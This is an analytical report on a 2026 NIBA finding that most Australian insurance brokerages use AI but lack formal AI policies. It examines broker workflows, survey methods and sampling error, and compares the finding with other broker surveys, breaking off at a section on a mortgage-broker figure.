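# AI use and missing AI policies in Australian insurance brokerages: the 2026 NIBA finding

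## Insurance brokerages, their uses of AI, and what a formal policy is

Ninety-one per cent of Australian insurance brokerages have engaged with artificial intelligence (AI), according to research reported in October 2026 by their industry body, the National Insurance Brokers Association (NIBA). Most of the brokerages experimenting with AI have no formal policy to govern it, according to San Jose's *Most brokerages experimenting with AI lack a formal policy to govern it* (2026).

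### The broker's job

An insurance broker advises on and arranges insurance, and normally acts for the buyer. When a client, usually a business, asks for cover, the broker finds out what the client owns and does, and advises on which risks to insure and for how much. The broker then describes the business to several insurers, compares their terms and places the policy the client chooses. During the year, the broker updates the cover as the business changes. After a loss, the broker submits the claim and argues for the client if the insurer refuses it or offers too little. NIBA set out this range of services, from assessing risk to advocacy in a claim, in an earlier edition of its *Insurance Brokers Code of Practice*, a set of standards to which brokers can subscribe.

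Brokers represent policyholders, not insurers, NIBA (2022) told the federal Treasury in a submission. Deloitte's *Economic value of insurance brokers*, a report for NIBA, by contrast defines insurers' agents as sales representatives aligned with one or more insurers. An exception can arise when an insurer authorises a broker to issue policies on its behalf, an arrangement called a binder. For that business, the broker may be acting for the insurer. According to *Insurance Brokers Code of Practice*, a guide from the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), brokers who subscribe to the code undertake to tell clients whom they act for.

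### Licences, networks and the size of the trade

To advise on or arrange insurance, a firm needs an Australian financial services (AFS) licence or must work as the authorised representative of a firm that has one. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, issues the licences. NIBA's *Data to Direction* (2026), a report on the structure of the trade, found that 78% of brokerages hold their own licence. The rest presumably work under another firm's. One licence can cover many businesses. McLardy McShane Partners, for example, is a licence holder with more than 190 corporate authorised representatives, according to NIBA's *2026 Convention Program*.

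Brokerages can also belong to a broker network, which provides shared services to its members. Steadfast, the largest by premium, has a division that works on governance, risk and compliance across its network. A rule about AI may therefore come from the brokerage itself, the licence holder above it, or a network that offers one to its members. In introducing its *Insurance Brokers Code of Practice*, NIBA points out that the same laws bind licensed brokers and authorised representatives. The new edition of the code takes effect on 1 January 2027.

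Brokers handled A$35.6 billion of premiums in the year to June 2025, or 46% of all general insurance written in Australia. General insurance includes property, vehicle and liability cover but excludes life and health insurance. Libatique (2026) reported in *Nearly half of Australia's general insurance running through brokers* that the research firm CoreData compiled these figures for NIBA, with the insurer Allianz Australia as partner, from a broker survey and industry data. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) make up 44% of brokers' clients, and 52% of the policies brokers place are commercial.

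A few large groups place most of the premium in Australian insurance broking. According to Libatique's summary, Steadfast accounts for 34% of the premium brokers place, the multinational Marsh for 20% and its rival Aon for 13%. Steadfast's share is the combined business of many separate brokerages. In an older submission to ASIC, NIBA counted around 420 member firms, five of them international, and described the majority as small businesses, largely with fewer than 15 people. A percentage of brokerages therefore mostly reflects small firms.

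### One renewal, step by step

Most commercial policies last a year, so renewals take up much of a broker's time. For example, a cabinet-making business with twelve staff might have a policy that covers its workshop, machinery, stock and public liability and expires on 30 June.

NIBA's *Draft Insurance Brokers Code of Practice* (2026), a consultation text for the new Code, requires brokers to tell clients at least 28 calendar days before expiry that renewal is approaching. NIBA acknowledged that renewal deadlines were the most significant area of non-compliance with the existing Code in 2025, as in previous years. Insurers that answer slowly or send their terms late can leave brokers even less time, as Insurance Business noted in *NIBA backs tougher broker disclosure rules but rejects most Code review recommendations*. This shortage of time is probably a good part of why AI appeals to brokers.

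To prepare, the broker can have an AI tool read last year's file and produce a pre-renewal report with the existing cover, past claims and questions for the client. The whole file goes into the tool, including names, addresses, turnover, payroll and the claims history. The most likely error is an out-of-date figure that nobody questions. Underinsurance often develops between renewals, as clients buy assets, renovate or update equipment, and NIBA's convention had a session on this. Say the cabinet maker's machinery would now cost A$1 million to replace but is still insured for A$600,000, and a fire destroys A$300,000 worth of it. If the policy has an average clause, which cuts a claim in proportion to how much of the full value is insured, the insurer pays 60% of the loss, or A$180,000, and the client bears the other A$120,000. Preventing underinsurance is one of the main things clients pay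 brokers for. *The impact brokers have on the Australian landscape* (2026), an article in the association's own NIBA Insurance Adviser Magazine, cites Deloitte research in which 40% of clients had been underinsured before they worked with a broker.

The broker then talks to the owner. An AI transcription tool can record the call and write the file note, the dated record of what the client asked for and what the broker advised. The recording includes everything said, even details that aren't required on any renewal form, such as a worker's back injury or a falling-out between the partners. If the note omits the owner's request to add a second shed, the shed may be uninsured, and the owner will have trouble proving the request later.

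Next the broker needs to know which insurers are willing to cover a woodworking business this year, since sawdust and solvents burn easily and some insurers avoid them. A chatbot can help with this research given only an occupation and a postcode, so the broker reveals almost nothing about the client. If its answer is out of date, the client loses a few of its 28 days or misses a better offer. AI can also draft the submission, the description of the business that the broker sends to insurers, but for that it needs the client's full file. If the draft leaves out the spray booth, the insurer prices the wrong risk and may later reduce or refuse a claim for a fire that starts there.

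Quotes come with policy wordings, often dozens of pages each, and summarising them is an obvious use for a language model. The standard wording is usually public, but the accompanying schedule is not, because it contains the client's name, address and sums insured. A summary can read well and still omit a condition, such as a duty to empty the dust extractor every day. A client who doesn't know about the condition may breach it and could lose part or all of a claim.

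Comparing the quotes with AI exposes the same details, along with each insurer's prices and terms. Suppose one insurer quotes A$18,000 with flood cover and another quotes A$15,500 without it. If an AI-made table shows flood cover for both, the owner would reasonably choose the cheaper policy to save A$2,500 and end up uninsured against floods.

The letter of advice puts all of this in one document, with the broker's recommendation and reasons. AI drafts such letters quickly and fluently. A mistake in the letter does more harm than one in a working table, because the owner reads the letter and acts on it. Once the owner accepts, the broker instructs the insurer and completes the file. NIBA's draft Code would require brokers to keep complete, accurate and secure records. NIBA explained that this raises record-keeping from good practice to an obligation. An AI-written note that nobody has checked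 might not meet the requirement for accuracy.

In *AI is coming for insurance's middle*, Wood judged submission handling, product comparison, file summaries and claims updates to be the parts of insurance work most open to AI, with advice and claims advocacy safer. Clients seem to draw a similar line. Wood cites a 2026 index by the insurer Vero in which SMEs were fairly comfortable with AI filling in quotes and comparing products, but much less comfortable with it making judgments on claims. The renewal suggests some caution about that division, though, because a product comparison treated as administration can also serve as advice, which becomes clear when the comparison is wrong.

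### General chatbots and tools built for brokers

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot can work on any text a user gives it. It has no link to the brokerage's client records unless someone sets one up, so the broker pastes in or uploads whatever the task needs. Anyone can open a personal account in a few minutes. The supplier's consumer terms govern how long the supplier keeps the text and whether it may use the text to train later models, and the brokerage has no record of what the broker shared. With a business account, the brokerage can choose the settings and see who has access. A principal (the owner or head of a brokerage) can therefore judge little of the risk from the brand name alone.

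Unapproved AI use means staff using AI tools without the firm's knowledge or permission. Australian data suggest staff are adopting AI faster than their firms, as Wood reported in *Brokers are using AI but many brokerages haven't written the rules yet* (2026).

Some AI tools are designed specifically for brokers' documents and routines. One Australian example is COVA, which the Community Broker Network (CBN), a network of more than 1,400 brokers, has introduced to its members. *CBN brings AI into everyday broker workflows* (San Jose, 2026) reports that more than 400 of them use it for policy comparisons, pre-renewal reports, market scans and client summaries. A newer feature, Cova Agent, helps semi-autonomously with renewals, quote preparation and client communications, while the broker remains responsible for review and sign-off. By CBN's own figures, brokers save an average of more than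 five hours a week. Policy reviews that once took 30 to 45 minutes now take under a minute to generate.

That last figure covers the time taken to produce the review, but not the time a broker needs to check it. The old 30 to 45 minutes included a person reading the policy. Checking the result against the policy wording uses up some of the time saved, but if the broker signs without checking, the client receives a review that nobody has read.

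Another Australian product, Brokernote, works with close to 100 brokerages, according to its founder's entry in NIBA's convention program. The largest brokers can build their own tools; Marsh McLennan, for example, has an in-house system called LenAI. *Insurance Brokers and AI* (Meggitt, 2026) cites LenAI as an example of the systems that many brokers hope will free them for the human side of the work. A brokerage that buys or builds such a tool has decided which product its staff should use, but not whether they may also use a chatbot or who must read a comparison before the client gets it.

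### A formal policy and the things people mistake for one

A formal AI policy is a written document, approved by the firm, that sets out which AI tools staff may use, for what work, with which data and with what checks. In the cabinet maker's case, it would specify whether the broker may upload the claims history to a chatbot and whether a second person must check the flood column against the two wordings.

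AI governance is the set of arrangements by which a firm controls its use of AI. The policy is one part, along with a named person in charge, records of risks, training, checks on whether staff follow the rules, and terms with suppliers. In August 2026 the US insurance regulators' association published minutes of a discussion in which panellists from a law firm and a governance company recommended committees drawn from across the business, an inventory of AI systems, and more scrutiny for riskier uses. They wanted all this built into a company's existing controls (NAIC, 2026). Such a committee makes little sense in an office of five, but an inventory may need only half a page.

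A firm can have a policy but little governance, for instance if no one has opened the policy since it was approved. Surveys sometimes count the two separately. In Business Wire's *Financial services firms rapidly integrate AI* (2025), which covers financial firms in general, 70% had policies on employees' use of AI and 48% had a formal AI governance committee.

An AI strategy is a plan for what the firm wants to gain from AI and how it will get there. One example is "Halve the time we spend on SME renewals by the end of next year". A broker could follow that strategy fully while pasting client files into a personal account. In practice, strategy and policy are easily confused. For example, one session at NIBA's 2026 convention covered the governance, privacy and security risks of AI tools, and promised brokers a clearer framework for "developing or refining their own AI strategy".

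A risk register is a firm's written list of its risks, with an owner and controls for each. An entry might read, "Staff may disclose client information to an AI supplier. Owner: the principal. Control: approved tools only." Staff can't follow that control unless the firm has also written down which tools it approves.

A brokerage's rule can also be unwritten, such as a spoken instruction not to put client names into ChatGPT. In a small office, this may work quite well. The principal of a five-person brokerage sits within earshot of the staff, sees many of the letters before they go out and can answer questions on the spot. The firm is unlikely to have a compliance officer to draft a policy, and the principal who would have to write it is also handling renewals. The tools also keep changing, so a list of approved products can be out of date within months. For such a firm, a spoken rule takes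 less work than a written one, at least until something goes wrong.

The weaknesses show when the principal is away or someone new starts. One broker may take the rule to mean that a file is safe once the client's name is removed, even though the street address and claims history still identify the business. Another may think it applies to ChatGPT but not to a phone's transcription tool. If a client later complains, the firm has nothing in writing to show what it told its staff.

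Firms in this position are hard to sort into those with a policy and those without. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reported that 13% of US insurance agencies had a formal AI policy and 56% had none, which leaves about three in ten in neither group. In Australia, if the five-person brokerage is an authorised representative, its licence holder may have a written policy that covers it, so the principal could honestly answer either yes or no when asked whether the firm has one.

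## What the NIBA research measured and what its figures can bear

San Jose's article on the NIBA research appeared on 26 October 2026, six days after the association's annual convention ended. Besides the 91% and the majority without a formal policy, San Jose reports in the headline and summary that governance is lagging as regulators plan closer scrutiny of AI in the industry.

NIBA does not appear to have made any report or release on the research public. In late November, its home page carried news about the 2027 Code, a tax change for family trusts and the association's awards, but nothing about AI research. It is therefore hard to establish the survey's title, whether NIBA had a partner, who ran the survey and when, how many people answered, and what the questions were. The exact share of brokerages without a policy is also missing, as are any split by firm size and any recommendations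 NIBA made.

It is also unclear whether the AI findings come from a separate study. *Brokers now choosing networks for culture over compliance, NIBA research reveals* (Libatique, 2026), published three days before San Jose's article, describes NIBA research on authorised representative networks. If both sets of findings come from one study, the sample may include many authorised representatives, whose only AI policy may be the licence holder's.

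The convention ran from 18 to 20 October on the Gold Coast under the theme "Future Ready", as NIBA had announced. NIBA's published program lists several sessions on AI, mostly with speakers from technology suppliers, but none that launches research on it. A manager from DXC Technology covered accountable AI and human oversight, and a Microsoft consultant took the session on governance and privacy risks. *NIBA launches internship guide for brokerages as Gold Coast convention passes 1,000* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Richard Klipin, NIBA's chief executive, took a show of hands on AI in his opening address. A show of hands can't produce a percentage of brokerages, because insurers and software suppliers attend the convention as well as brokers, and ten people from one firm can all raise their hands.

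### What it takes to count as engaged

Engaging with AI can mean using it on every renewal or, on a loose reading, asking ChatGPT to write a speech or sitting through a supplier's demonstration and buying nothing. Among US insurance agencies, Independent Agent found 33% just experimenting, 22% using AI in limited areas and 8% with AI embedded in daily work, so the share engaged with AI could be reported as 63% or 8%, depending on the definition. The word "experimenting" in San Jose's headline suggests something lighter than daily use, although a headline writer may have chosen it for variety.

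The figure is also a percentage of firms, and a firm may count as engaged with AI because of one employee. If only one in five people in insurance broking used AI, each independently of their colleagues, the chance that nobody in an eleven-person brokerage used it would be 0.8^11, or about 9%. A survey could then report that 91% of eleven-person brokerages had engaged with AI, even though 80% of their staff did not use it. For three-person brokerages, the figure would be only 49%. Real colleagues copy each other, so the actual percentages would differ, but the percentage of firms will nearly always be higher than the percentage of people.

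In the Community Broker Network, for example, roughly three in ten brokers use COVA, yet any brokerage in the network could answer that it has engaged with AI, since the tool is available to it.

How to interpret the figures depends heavily on who answered the survey. A principal knows which subscriptions the firm pays for but may not know that a junior broker drafts letters with AI on a personal account. If staff are ahead of their firms in using AI, as Wood reported, a survey of principals might understate the share of brokerages engaged with it. A survey of employees could overstate the share of firms without a policy, because some employees will not know that their firm has one. A policy they don't know about can't guide their work, however, so their answer would still be partly true in practice.

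"Formal policy" is also open to interpretation. A brokerage might have one paragraph on chatbots in its privacy manual, or a draft that the principal hasn't approved. Whether such a firm answers yes or no probably depends on the options it is given. The coverage has also used broader terms, such as "governance structures" and "guardrails", but the finding concerns a written policy. A brokerage without one may still have an approved tool, a supplier contract and a second person who reads every comparison.

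### Most of which brokerages?

In San Jose's headline, "most" refers to brokerages experimenting with AI. If these are the same firms as the 91% that have engaged with AI, then more than half of that 91%, or more than 45.5% of all brokerages, use AI without a formal policy.

The headline may be a simplification, though, and NIBA may have asked all 200 brokerages about policies, including those that don't use AI. In that case, most brokerages could lack a policy even if most AI-using brokerages have one. Suppose 100 brokerages have no policy, including all 18 that have never engaged with AI. The other 82 would be using AI without a policy, and they make up 41% of all brokerages and about 45% of the AI users. "Most" means more than half, so the guaranteed minimum is slightly above these figures.

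This minimum is plausible because a brokerage that never uses AI has little reason to write a policy about it, so nearly all of the 18 probably lack one. Under this reading, San Jose's headline would be certain to be true only if more than 54.5% of all brokerages lacked a policy. Removing the 9% that don't use AI would then still leave more than 45.5%, which is more than half of the 91% that do.

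"Experimenting" could also mean a stage before routine use, as it did in the US survey. Suppose 40% of brokerages are experimenting and another 51% use AI routinely. If most of the experimenters lack a policy, we can be sure only that more than 20% of all brokerages use AI without one. Nearly all the routine users might have policies, since they have had more time and more reason to write them.

| Group to which "most" refers | Minimum share of all brokerages that use AI without a policy | Minimum share of AI-using brokerages without a policy |
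|---|---|---|
| The 91% that have engaged with AI | More than 45.5% | More than 50% |
| All brokerages | More than 41% | More than about 45% |
| Brokerages still experimenting (40% of all, in the example) | More than 20% | More than about 22% |

The first row matches the plain meaning of the headline and is the reasonable one to use until NIBA publishes the question. But "most" could mean 52%, in which case nearly half of the AI-using brokerages would have a policy that the others could copy, or as much as 95%, which would make such policies rare.

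### Sampling error and who answered

A survey reaches some brokerages and misses others, so its result can differ by chance from the true figure. Statisticians call this sampling error. The number of responses in 2026 isn't known, but NIBA's survey of the previous year had 418, which will do as an illustration. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share the survey found and n is the number of responses. With p = 0.91 and n = 418, the margin is 0.027, or about 2.7 percentage points either way. The true share would probably lie between 88% and 94%, and either figure would support the same headline.

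The finding that most AI users had no policy is less certain. Of the 418 respondents, 91%, or about 380, used AI. If 55% of those users had no policy, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, and the true share could be as low as half. Chance alone could therefore make an even split look like a majority, unless the share in the sample was well above half.

Australian insurance broking is a small trade, which may slightly reduce the survey's margin of error. In its December magazine, NIBA (2025) counted 622 intermediaries that, as of June 2025, placed business with insurers authorised by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers. If 418 of these firms had answered, the survey would have covered two-thirds of the trade, and the margin of error on the 91% figure would shrink to about 1.6 percentage points.

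The 418 responses probably did not come from 418 different firms. In its review of the year to October 2025, NIBA (2025) reported 14,264 members, of which 378 were principal members, which appear to be the member firms. If every respondent worked for one of those firms, at least 40 responses came from a firm that had already sent one. A survey could also count each business operating under another firm's licence as a separate brokerage, or count all the businesses under that licence as one.

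Multiple replies from the same firm would reduce the effective sample size and give large firms more weight. If 209 firms each sent in two identical replies, the 418 responses would provide only as much information as 209, and the margin of error at 91% would widen to 3.9 percentage points. The effect on weighting can be larger. In a group of 100 brokerages where all ten large firms and 54 of the 90 small firms use AI, the true share is 64%. If each large firm sent ten replies and each small firm sent one, 154 of the 190 replies, or 81%, would come from firms that use AI. A careful researcher would remove the duplicates or weight the replies, and NIBA's may well have done so.

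The same distortion would probably have the opposite effect on the policy finding. Large brokerages have compliance staff and are more likely to have a written policy, so extra replies from them would make missing policies look less common than they are.

Self-selection could matter more than either of these, because a broker who has no use for AI may well ignore a survey about it. Suppose 300 of 400 brokerages, or 75%, use AI. If half of the users but only 15 of the 100 non-users respond, 150 of the 165 replies, or 91%, come from users. That is 16 points too high, about six times the sampling error in the earlier illustration. Surveying ten times as many brokerages would not fix this, because non-users would still be less likely to respond.

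The effect of self-selection on the policy figure is harder to predict. Principals who have recently written an AI policy may be more willing to respond than those who have put it off, which would make policies look more common than they are. But principals who are worried about not having a policy may also respond, hoping that NIBA will supply a template.

A survey sent through NIBA's membership would also miss some of the smallest firms. By the association's own figure, its members account for 96% of brokers' premiums. If its 378 principal members and the 622 intermediaries are comparable counts, roughly 240 firms outside NIBA share the other 4%, and most of them must be tiny. Such firms may use AI less because they have fewer people who might try it, and they are unlikely to have many written policies of any kind. Leaving them out would barely affect a figure about premiums but could change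 a percentage of brokerages by several points.

### The 2025 survey and why it is not a baseline

NIBA had already asked brokers about technology a year earlier. NIBA's *Ready or Reacting?* (2025), the first in a planned series of reports, came out at the 2025 convention. The Community Broker Network was its partner, and CoreData contributed to the research, according to NIBA's release (2025). The report drew on 418 survey responses and 13 interviews. The interviews can suggest why brokers feel as they do, but 13 are too few for percentages.

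The survey asked brokers about the likely effect of each of eight forces that might disrupt broking by 2035, and about how prepared they felt. Insurance News reported that 83% expected advances in technology and automation to have a significant impact, and 61% felt prepared for this. If both figures are shares of all respondents, at least 22% expected a significant impact without feeling prepared for it. That share could be as high as 39% if everyone who felt unprepared also expected a significant impact.

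The other answers make the 61% look less specific to technology. About 86% of respondents thought more regulation was likely, and 62% felt their business was ready for it. Expanding into new kinds of risk seemed necessary to 76%, and 64% felt prepared to do so. Readiness stays between 61% and 64% across three different subjects, which suggests that the answers partly reflect brokers' general confidence in their business.

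The 83% from the 2025 survey and the 91% from the 2026 survey are not comparable, because the first is a forecast about technology in general over ten years and the second describes what brokerages have already done with AI. A broker who had never used a chatbot could have been among the 83%, and one who used ChatGPT daily but thought it overrated could have been left out. The 2025 figures also describe people, while the 2026 figure describes firms.

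Feeling prepared is also a poor measure of whether a firm has an AI policy. A broker may feel prepared because the firm has replaced its client database, yet have no rule about AI, while another may have a policy and still feel quite unprepared, perhaps because writing it raised so many questions. The 39% who did not feel prepared in 2025 therefore can't serve as a baseline for the share without a policy. To measure a trend, NIBA would need to put the same question to a similar sample twice.

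NIBA has linked its 2025 figures to AI more closely than the survey question did. An article in its October magazine, NIBA (2025), opens with the use of AI to assess risks and simple claims, then gives the 83% and 61%. It also reports that larger companies were investing heavily in technology while smaller brokerages often struggled with the cost and expertise required. If that was still true a year later, one overall percentage would hide large differences between firms, such as between a multinational with its own AI system and legal department and a five-person office. NIBA's figures by firm size, if it has them, would probably be more useful than the 91%.

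### Klipin's reading and NIBA's interest

Klipin interprets the 2026 result to mean that AI adoption has outpaced risk frameworks. In the Insurance Business video *Brokers adopt AI faster than they build guardrails, NIBA finds*, he also argues that brokers must take responsibility for overseeing AI before anything leaves the firm.

The first part is a claim about speed, which a single survey can't measure. A survey can show that more brokerages use AI than have policies for it at one date, but not whether that gap is growing or closing as firms write policies. Klipin's description is still plausible, because anyone can open a chatbot account in minutes, while writing a policy takes hours or longer.

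His second point is advice and doesn't depend on the percentages. In the cabinet maker's renewal, a broker following it would check the flood column and the letter of advice before the client sees either. Taken literally, it also covers uploading a client's file to an outside supplier's chatbot, because the file leaves the firm at that moment, long before there is a letter to check. A brokerage that reviewed only what it sent to clients would miss the upload.

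Klipin had made a similar point earlier, in Insurance Business' *AI, trust and the broker's next advice opportunity*, where he said, "The broker is the fiduciary, the trusted partner, and you can't outsource that." A fiduciary has a duty to act in another person's interest. His remark places responsibility on the broker, and it is also a good argument for having brokers at all when AI can compare policies.

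Making that argument is part of NIBA's job. It describes itself as the unified voice of the profession, and in the year to October 2025 it had 78 meetings with governments and regulators and made 23 formal submissions. Its research supports this work. NIBA writes in *From intermediary to indispensable*, an Insurance Business column on its first three reports, that the case for independent advice has never been stronger and "What has changed is our ability to prove it." According to NIBA, when the third report came out, Klipin welcomed data that showed how "comprehensive, capable and growth-oriented" the profession was. The Community Broker Network, a partner that backed the 2025 report, also has an interest because it provides an AI tool to its own brokers, though nothing indicates that this affected the results.

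Given these aims, NIBA has some reason to like the 91% figure, which makes its members look modern. It has less reason to publicise that most of the brokerages experimenting with AI have no formal policy, especially with regulators about to take an interest. That makes the policy finding somewhat more believable than a flattering one from the same source. But NIBA could also benefit from this finding. It provides training and guidance, which members have more reason to want if they lack policies, and it can tell regulators that it found the problem first and is dealing with it. None of this suggests that NIBA distorted the figures, but it makes the missing questionnaire and sample size matter more, since they would let an outsider check.

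## How the finding compares with other surveys of brokers and financial firms

AI adoption ranges from 20% to 93% in other surveys of brokers and financial firms. The share with a formal AI policy varies much less, from 3% to 18% in the surveys of insurance agencies and mortgage brokers that asked about one. These surveys therefore support NIBA's finding on missing policies more strongly than its 91% adoption figure.

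### Whom the surveys asked

The nearest US equivalent of an Australian brokerage is the independent agency, which offers policies from a choice of insurers. The agencies' trade association, the Big "I", emailed a survey to member agencies of various sizes. The *Tech Trends Report* (2026), from the association's Agents Council for Technology, draws on that survey. The results came out in February 2026 and show that 13% of agencies had a formal AI policy, but the association did not publish the number of replies.

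The association also runs a broader study every two years that covers agencies' staffing, growth and relations with insurers, according to Big “I”'s *2026 Tech & Marketing Signals* (2026). Recamara (2026), apparently drawing on this study, reported in *Independent agency revenue rose at three in four firms* that AI use among agencies had risen from 15% to 46% in two years.

In the UK, the software supplier Open GI commissioned a survey of 207 broking firms. Open GI's undated *Only 20% of brokers working with AI* reports that 80% had yet to implement AI.

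The highest adoption figure comes from a survey of Australian financial organisations rather than brokerages. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney surveyed 27 organisations in 2025. Libatique (2026), in *Insurers’ AI confidence gap puts brokers on notice*, reports that 93% were using AI and 74% rated their risk management as effective for AI, but fewer than a third had AI-specific items on their risk register.

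Two larger surveys questioned individuals. In one, the insurer Liberty Mutual surveyed 1,149 principals and staff of US agencies online in December 2025, using its own panel lists. Its *Insights from the 2026 Independent Agency Growth Study* (2026) reports that 65% had used AI for work in the past year. Only 14% said their agency had implemented an AI tool, and 18% said it had a well-defined policy on AI.

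Connective supplies a software platform to Australian mortgage brokers. For *The state of AI readiness in Australian broking* (February 2026), it surveyed more than 300 brokers in home, commercial and asset finance, including both members and non-members. It found that 65% had no AI strategy or documented plan, over 40% had no governance framework and 3% had a formal AI policy.

The design firm Cake & Arrow interviewed 16 US agents and brokers in 13 states. Most said their firms had either no AI governance or only informal arrangements, according to Risk & Insurance's *Insurance Agents Are Using AI Faster Than Their Firms Can Govern It* (2026).

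Zywave, which sells software to insurance brokers, surveyed brokers' clients rather than brokers. Its *2026 Broker Services Survey* (2026) asked more than 1,400 US employers what they expect of a broker. *Clients now expect brokers to lead on AI, not just advice* (Recamara, 2026) reports that failure to adopt modern technology and AI entered the top eight reasons for switching brokers for the first time. This is evidence that brokers are under pressure to use AI, but it doesn't show how many use it or have a policy on it.

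Recamara's article repeats the Big "I" council's finding that 55% of agencies have no written AI policy. Recamara treats the council's survey as independent support for Zywave's. The two surveys are separate, but the council lists Zywave among its company partners and thanks two Zywave employees for contributing to its report.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | AI use | Policy or other controls | Sponsor's business |
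|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big “I” Agents Council for Technology | February 2026 | US agencies, number unpublished | 63% at least experimenting | 13% formal policy, 56% none | Trade association with technology partners |
| Big “I”, two-yearly study | September 2026 | US agencies | 46%, up from 15% | No figure | Trade association |
| Liberty Mutual | December 2025 | 1,149 US agency principals and staff | 65% personally; 14% said their agency had a tool | 18% well-defined policy | Insurance sold through agencies |
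| Cake & Arrow, in Risk & Insurance | June 2026 | 16 US agents and brokers | Interviews only | Mostly none or informal | Design services |
| Zywave | July 2026 | Over 1,400 US employers | No figure for brokers | No figure for brokers | Broker software, including AI |
| Open GI | Undated | 207 UK broking firms | 20% had implemented AI | No figure | Broker software |
| Connective | February 2026 | Over 300 Australian finance brokers | 74% regularly or occasionally | 3% formal policy, 11% draft | Mortgage broker platform, including AI |
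| Human Technology Institute, in Libatique | 2025 | 27 Australian financial organisations | 93% | Under a third had AI on the risk register | University research |

### Why adoption ranges from 20% to over 90%

Much of the range comes from the difference between a person using AI and a firm adopting it. Liberty Mutual measured both with the same respondents at the same time and found 65% for individual use and 14% for firm adoption. Differences in country, date or sample can't explain that 51-point gap. IA Magazine's *Agents Using AI Save 4 Hours a Week, Says Liberty Mutual Study* (2026) noted that most of the AI use was by individual employees rather than through anything their agency had set up.

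The share of firms with at least one AI user is higher still. If the 65% who use AI were spread randomly across agencies, more than 99% of five-person agencies would have a user. NIBA's 91% is easy to believe if it counts every brokerage where someone has used AI. But it is more than six times Liberty Mutual's figure if it counts only brokerages that have implemented a tool.

Firms may lag behind their staff in using AI because a firm has to make business decisions about it and change how the business runs, while an employee can use it to summarise a meeting without doing either. Only 29% of the principals in Liberty Mutual's survey said they knew enough about AI to make business decisions about it. Sellers suggested in *Agents are using AI. Their agencies mostly aren't* (2026) that suppliers may also underestimate how hard it is to change the way an agency runs.

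Some of this use is also hidden from the firm. Cake & Arrow interviewed an account manager who relied on a personal ChatGPT account to handle a large number of clients. She didn't know whether her employer allowed it and said, "I'm not asking a lot of questions."

Adoption figures also depend on whether they count firms that are trialling or exploring AI, or only those that have implemented it. Among the smaller firms in Open GI's survey, 9% had implemented AI, a third were exploring it and 57% had not started. Including the firms that were exploring AI would raise the adoption rate from 9% to about 42%.

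Surveys with similar answer options can produce similar results. In the Big "I" council's survey, 30% of agencies used AI in limited areas or daily work and another 33% were experimenting. *Independent Agents Are Past AI Hype* (Connors, 2026) cites a report from the software supplier Vertafore in which about a third of agencies were actively using AI and another third were experimenting.

Survey results on how often people use AI are less consistent. Recamara (2026) reports in *Agent-carrier friction eases but digital expectations open new front, report finds* that 35% of US agents use AI day to day. Cake & Arrow's report, published in the same month, cites Liberty Mutual data that put daily use at 8%. The 8% figure may be from an earlier year, or "day to day" may have meant routine rather than daily use.

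The mix of large and small firms affects the average too. In the UK, 45% of national brokers had implemented some AI, against 9% of regional and provincial ones. The overall figure was 20%, which implies that national brokers made up roughly 30% of the sample. If they had made up only 5%, the same adoption rates would have given an overall figure of 11%. Liberty Mutual also found that agencies with more than about ten employees, or at least US$5 million in annual premium, were more likely to have implemented a tool.

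AI use has grown so fast that a survey can soon be out of date. In Liberty Mutual's survey, the share of people who used AI for work rose from 37% to 65% in a year, and weekly use rose from 18% to 41%. This makes an undated survey such as Open GI's hard to compare with one from October 2026.

The rise in the Big "I" figures from 15% to 46% most likely reflects more agencies taking up AI. The closure of agencies that didn't use AI could explain only about one percentage point of it. *Independent Agencies Total About 37,000 in 2026, a Decrease from 2024* (Wells, 2026) reports that the number of independent agencies fell from about 39,000 in 2024 to 37,000 in 2026. Even if none of the 2,000 lost agencies had used AI, losing them would have raised the share only from 15% to about 16%.

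In some comparisons, however, the question and the sample matter more than the date. The Big "I" put AI use among agencies at 63% in February 2026, counting those that were only experimenting, and at 46% in September. Agencies are unlikely to have abandoned AI in between, so the 46% may exclude some of the experimenters. The February questionnaire was also called the "Agent Tech & AI Trends Survey", a title more likely to attract people interested in AI. The September study covered the whole business, so an agency with no interest in AI had more reason to answer.

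The size of the organisations surveyed probably explains much of the Human Technology Institute's 93% figure. If most of the 27 were large, nearly all of them would have been using AI somewhere by 2025. The sample was also small. The figure represents 25 organisations, and one more or one fewer would have changed it by almost four percentage points.

### How the answer options move the policy figure

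The US survey shows that firms somewhere between having a policy and having none can make a large difference to the results. PropertyCasualty360's figures leave out 31% of agencies. The release from Independent Agent accounts for most of them, reporting that 23% of agencies had a policy in development. The other 8% or so may have been unsure or skipped the question.

The share with no formal policy could therefore be any of three figures:

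- 56%, counting only agencies that have no policy at all
- 79%, adding those with a policy in development
- 87%, adding everyone else who did not report a formal policy

A policy in development is not yet a formal policy, and it is of little use to a broker who has to decide today whether to upload a client's file. The 79% figure is therefore the best match for NIBA's wording, and 87% is an upper limit.

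The council describes the question in two ways. According to the release, 55% of agencies do not have a written AI use policy. According to the full report, 56% have "no written policy or guidance on staff use of AI tools". The one-point difference hardly matters, but the word "guidance" could. An agency whose principal once emailed staff a list of things never to paste into ChatGPT has written guidance but arguably no policy. It would count as lacking a policy under the first description but not under the second.

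Liberty Mutual's respondents judged whether their agency had a "well-defined" policy. That wording excludes vague documents but might include clear rules that nobody has written down. Some staff may also not know what their agency has, and large agencies have more staff who could answer the survey. It is reassuring that, despite these differences, Liberty Mutual's 18% is only five points above the council's 13%.

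The Human Technology Institute's finding concerns risk registers rather than policies. Of the 27 organisations, 20 (74%) rated their risk management as effective for AI, but at most eight (fewer than a third) listed any AI-specific risk in their registers. At least 12 must therefore have rated their risk management as effective for AI without listing any such risk.

Those 12 may have been right, since an existing entry on data breaches or outside suppliers may cover much of the risk of using a chatbot. Such an entry is less likely to cover the risk that a chatbot writes a fluent summary that leaves out a policy condition. Either way, a firm's opinion that it manages AI well is weak evidence that it has written anything down.

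### Does a 3% figure mean that 97% have no policy?

The starkest claim about Australian brokers comes from Connective's survey, though it concerns mortgage brokers. Franklin writes in *Australian brokers aren’t behind on AI* that 97% have no formal AI policy, a figure evidently calculated by subtracting Connective's 3% from 100%.

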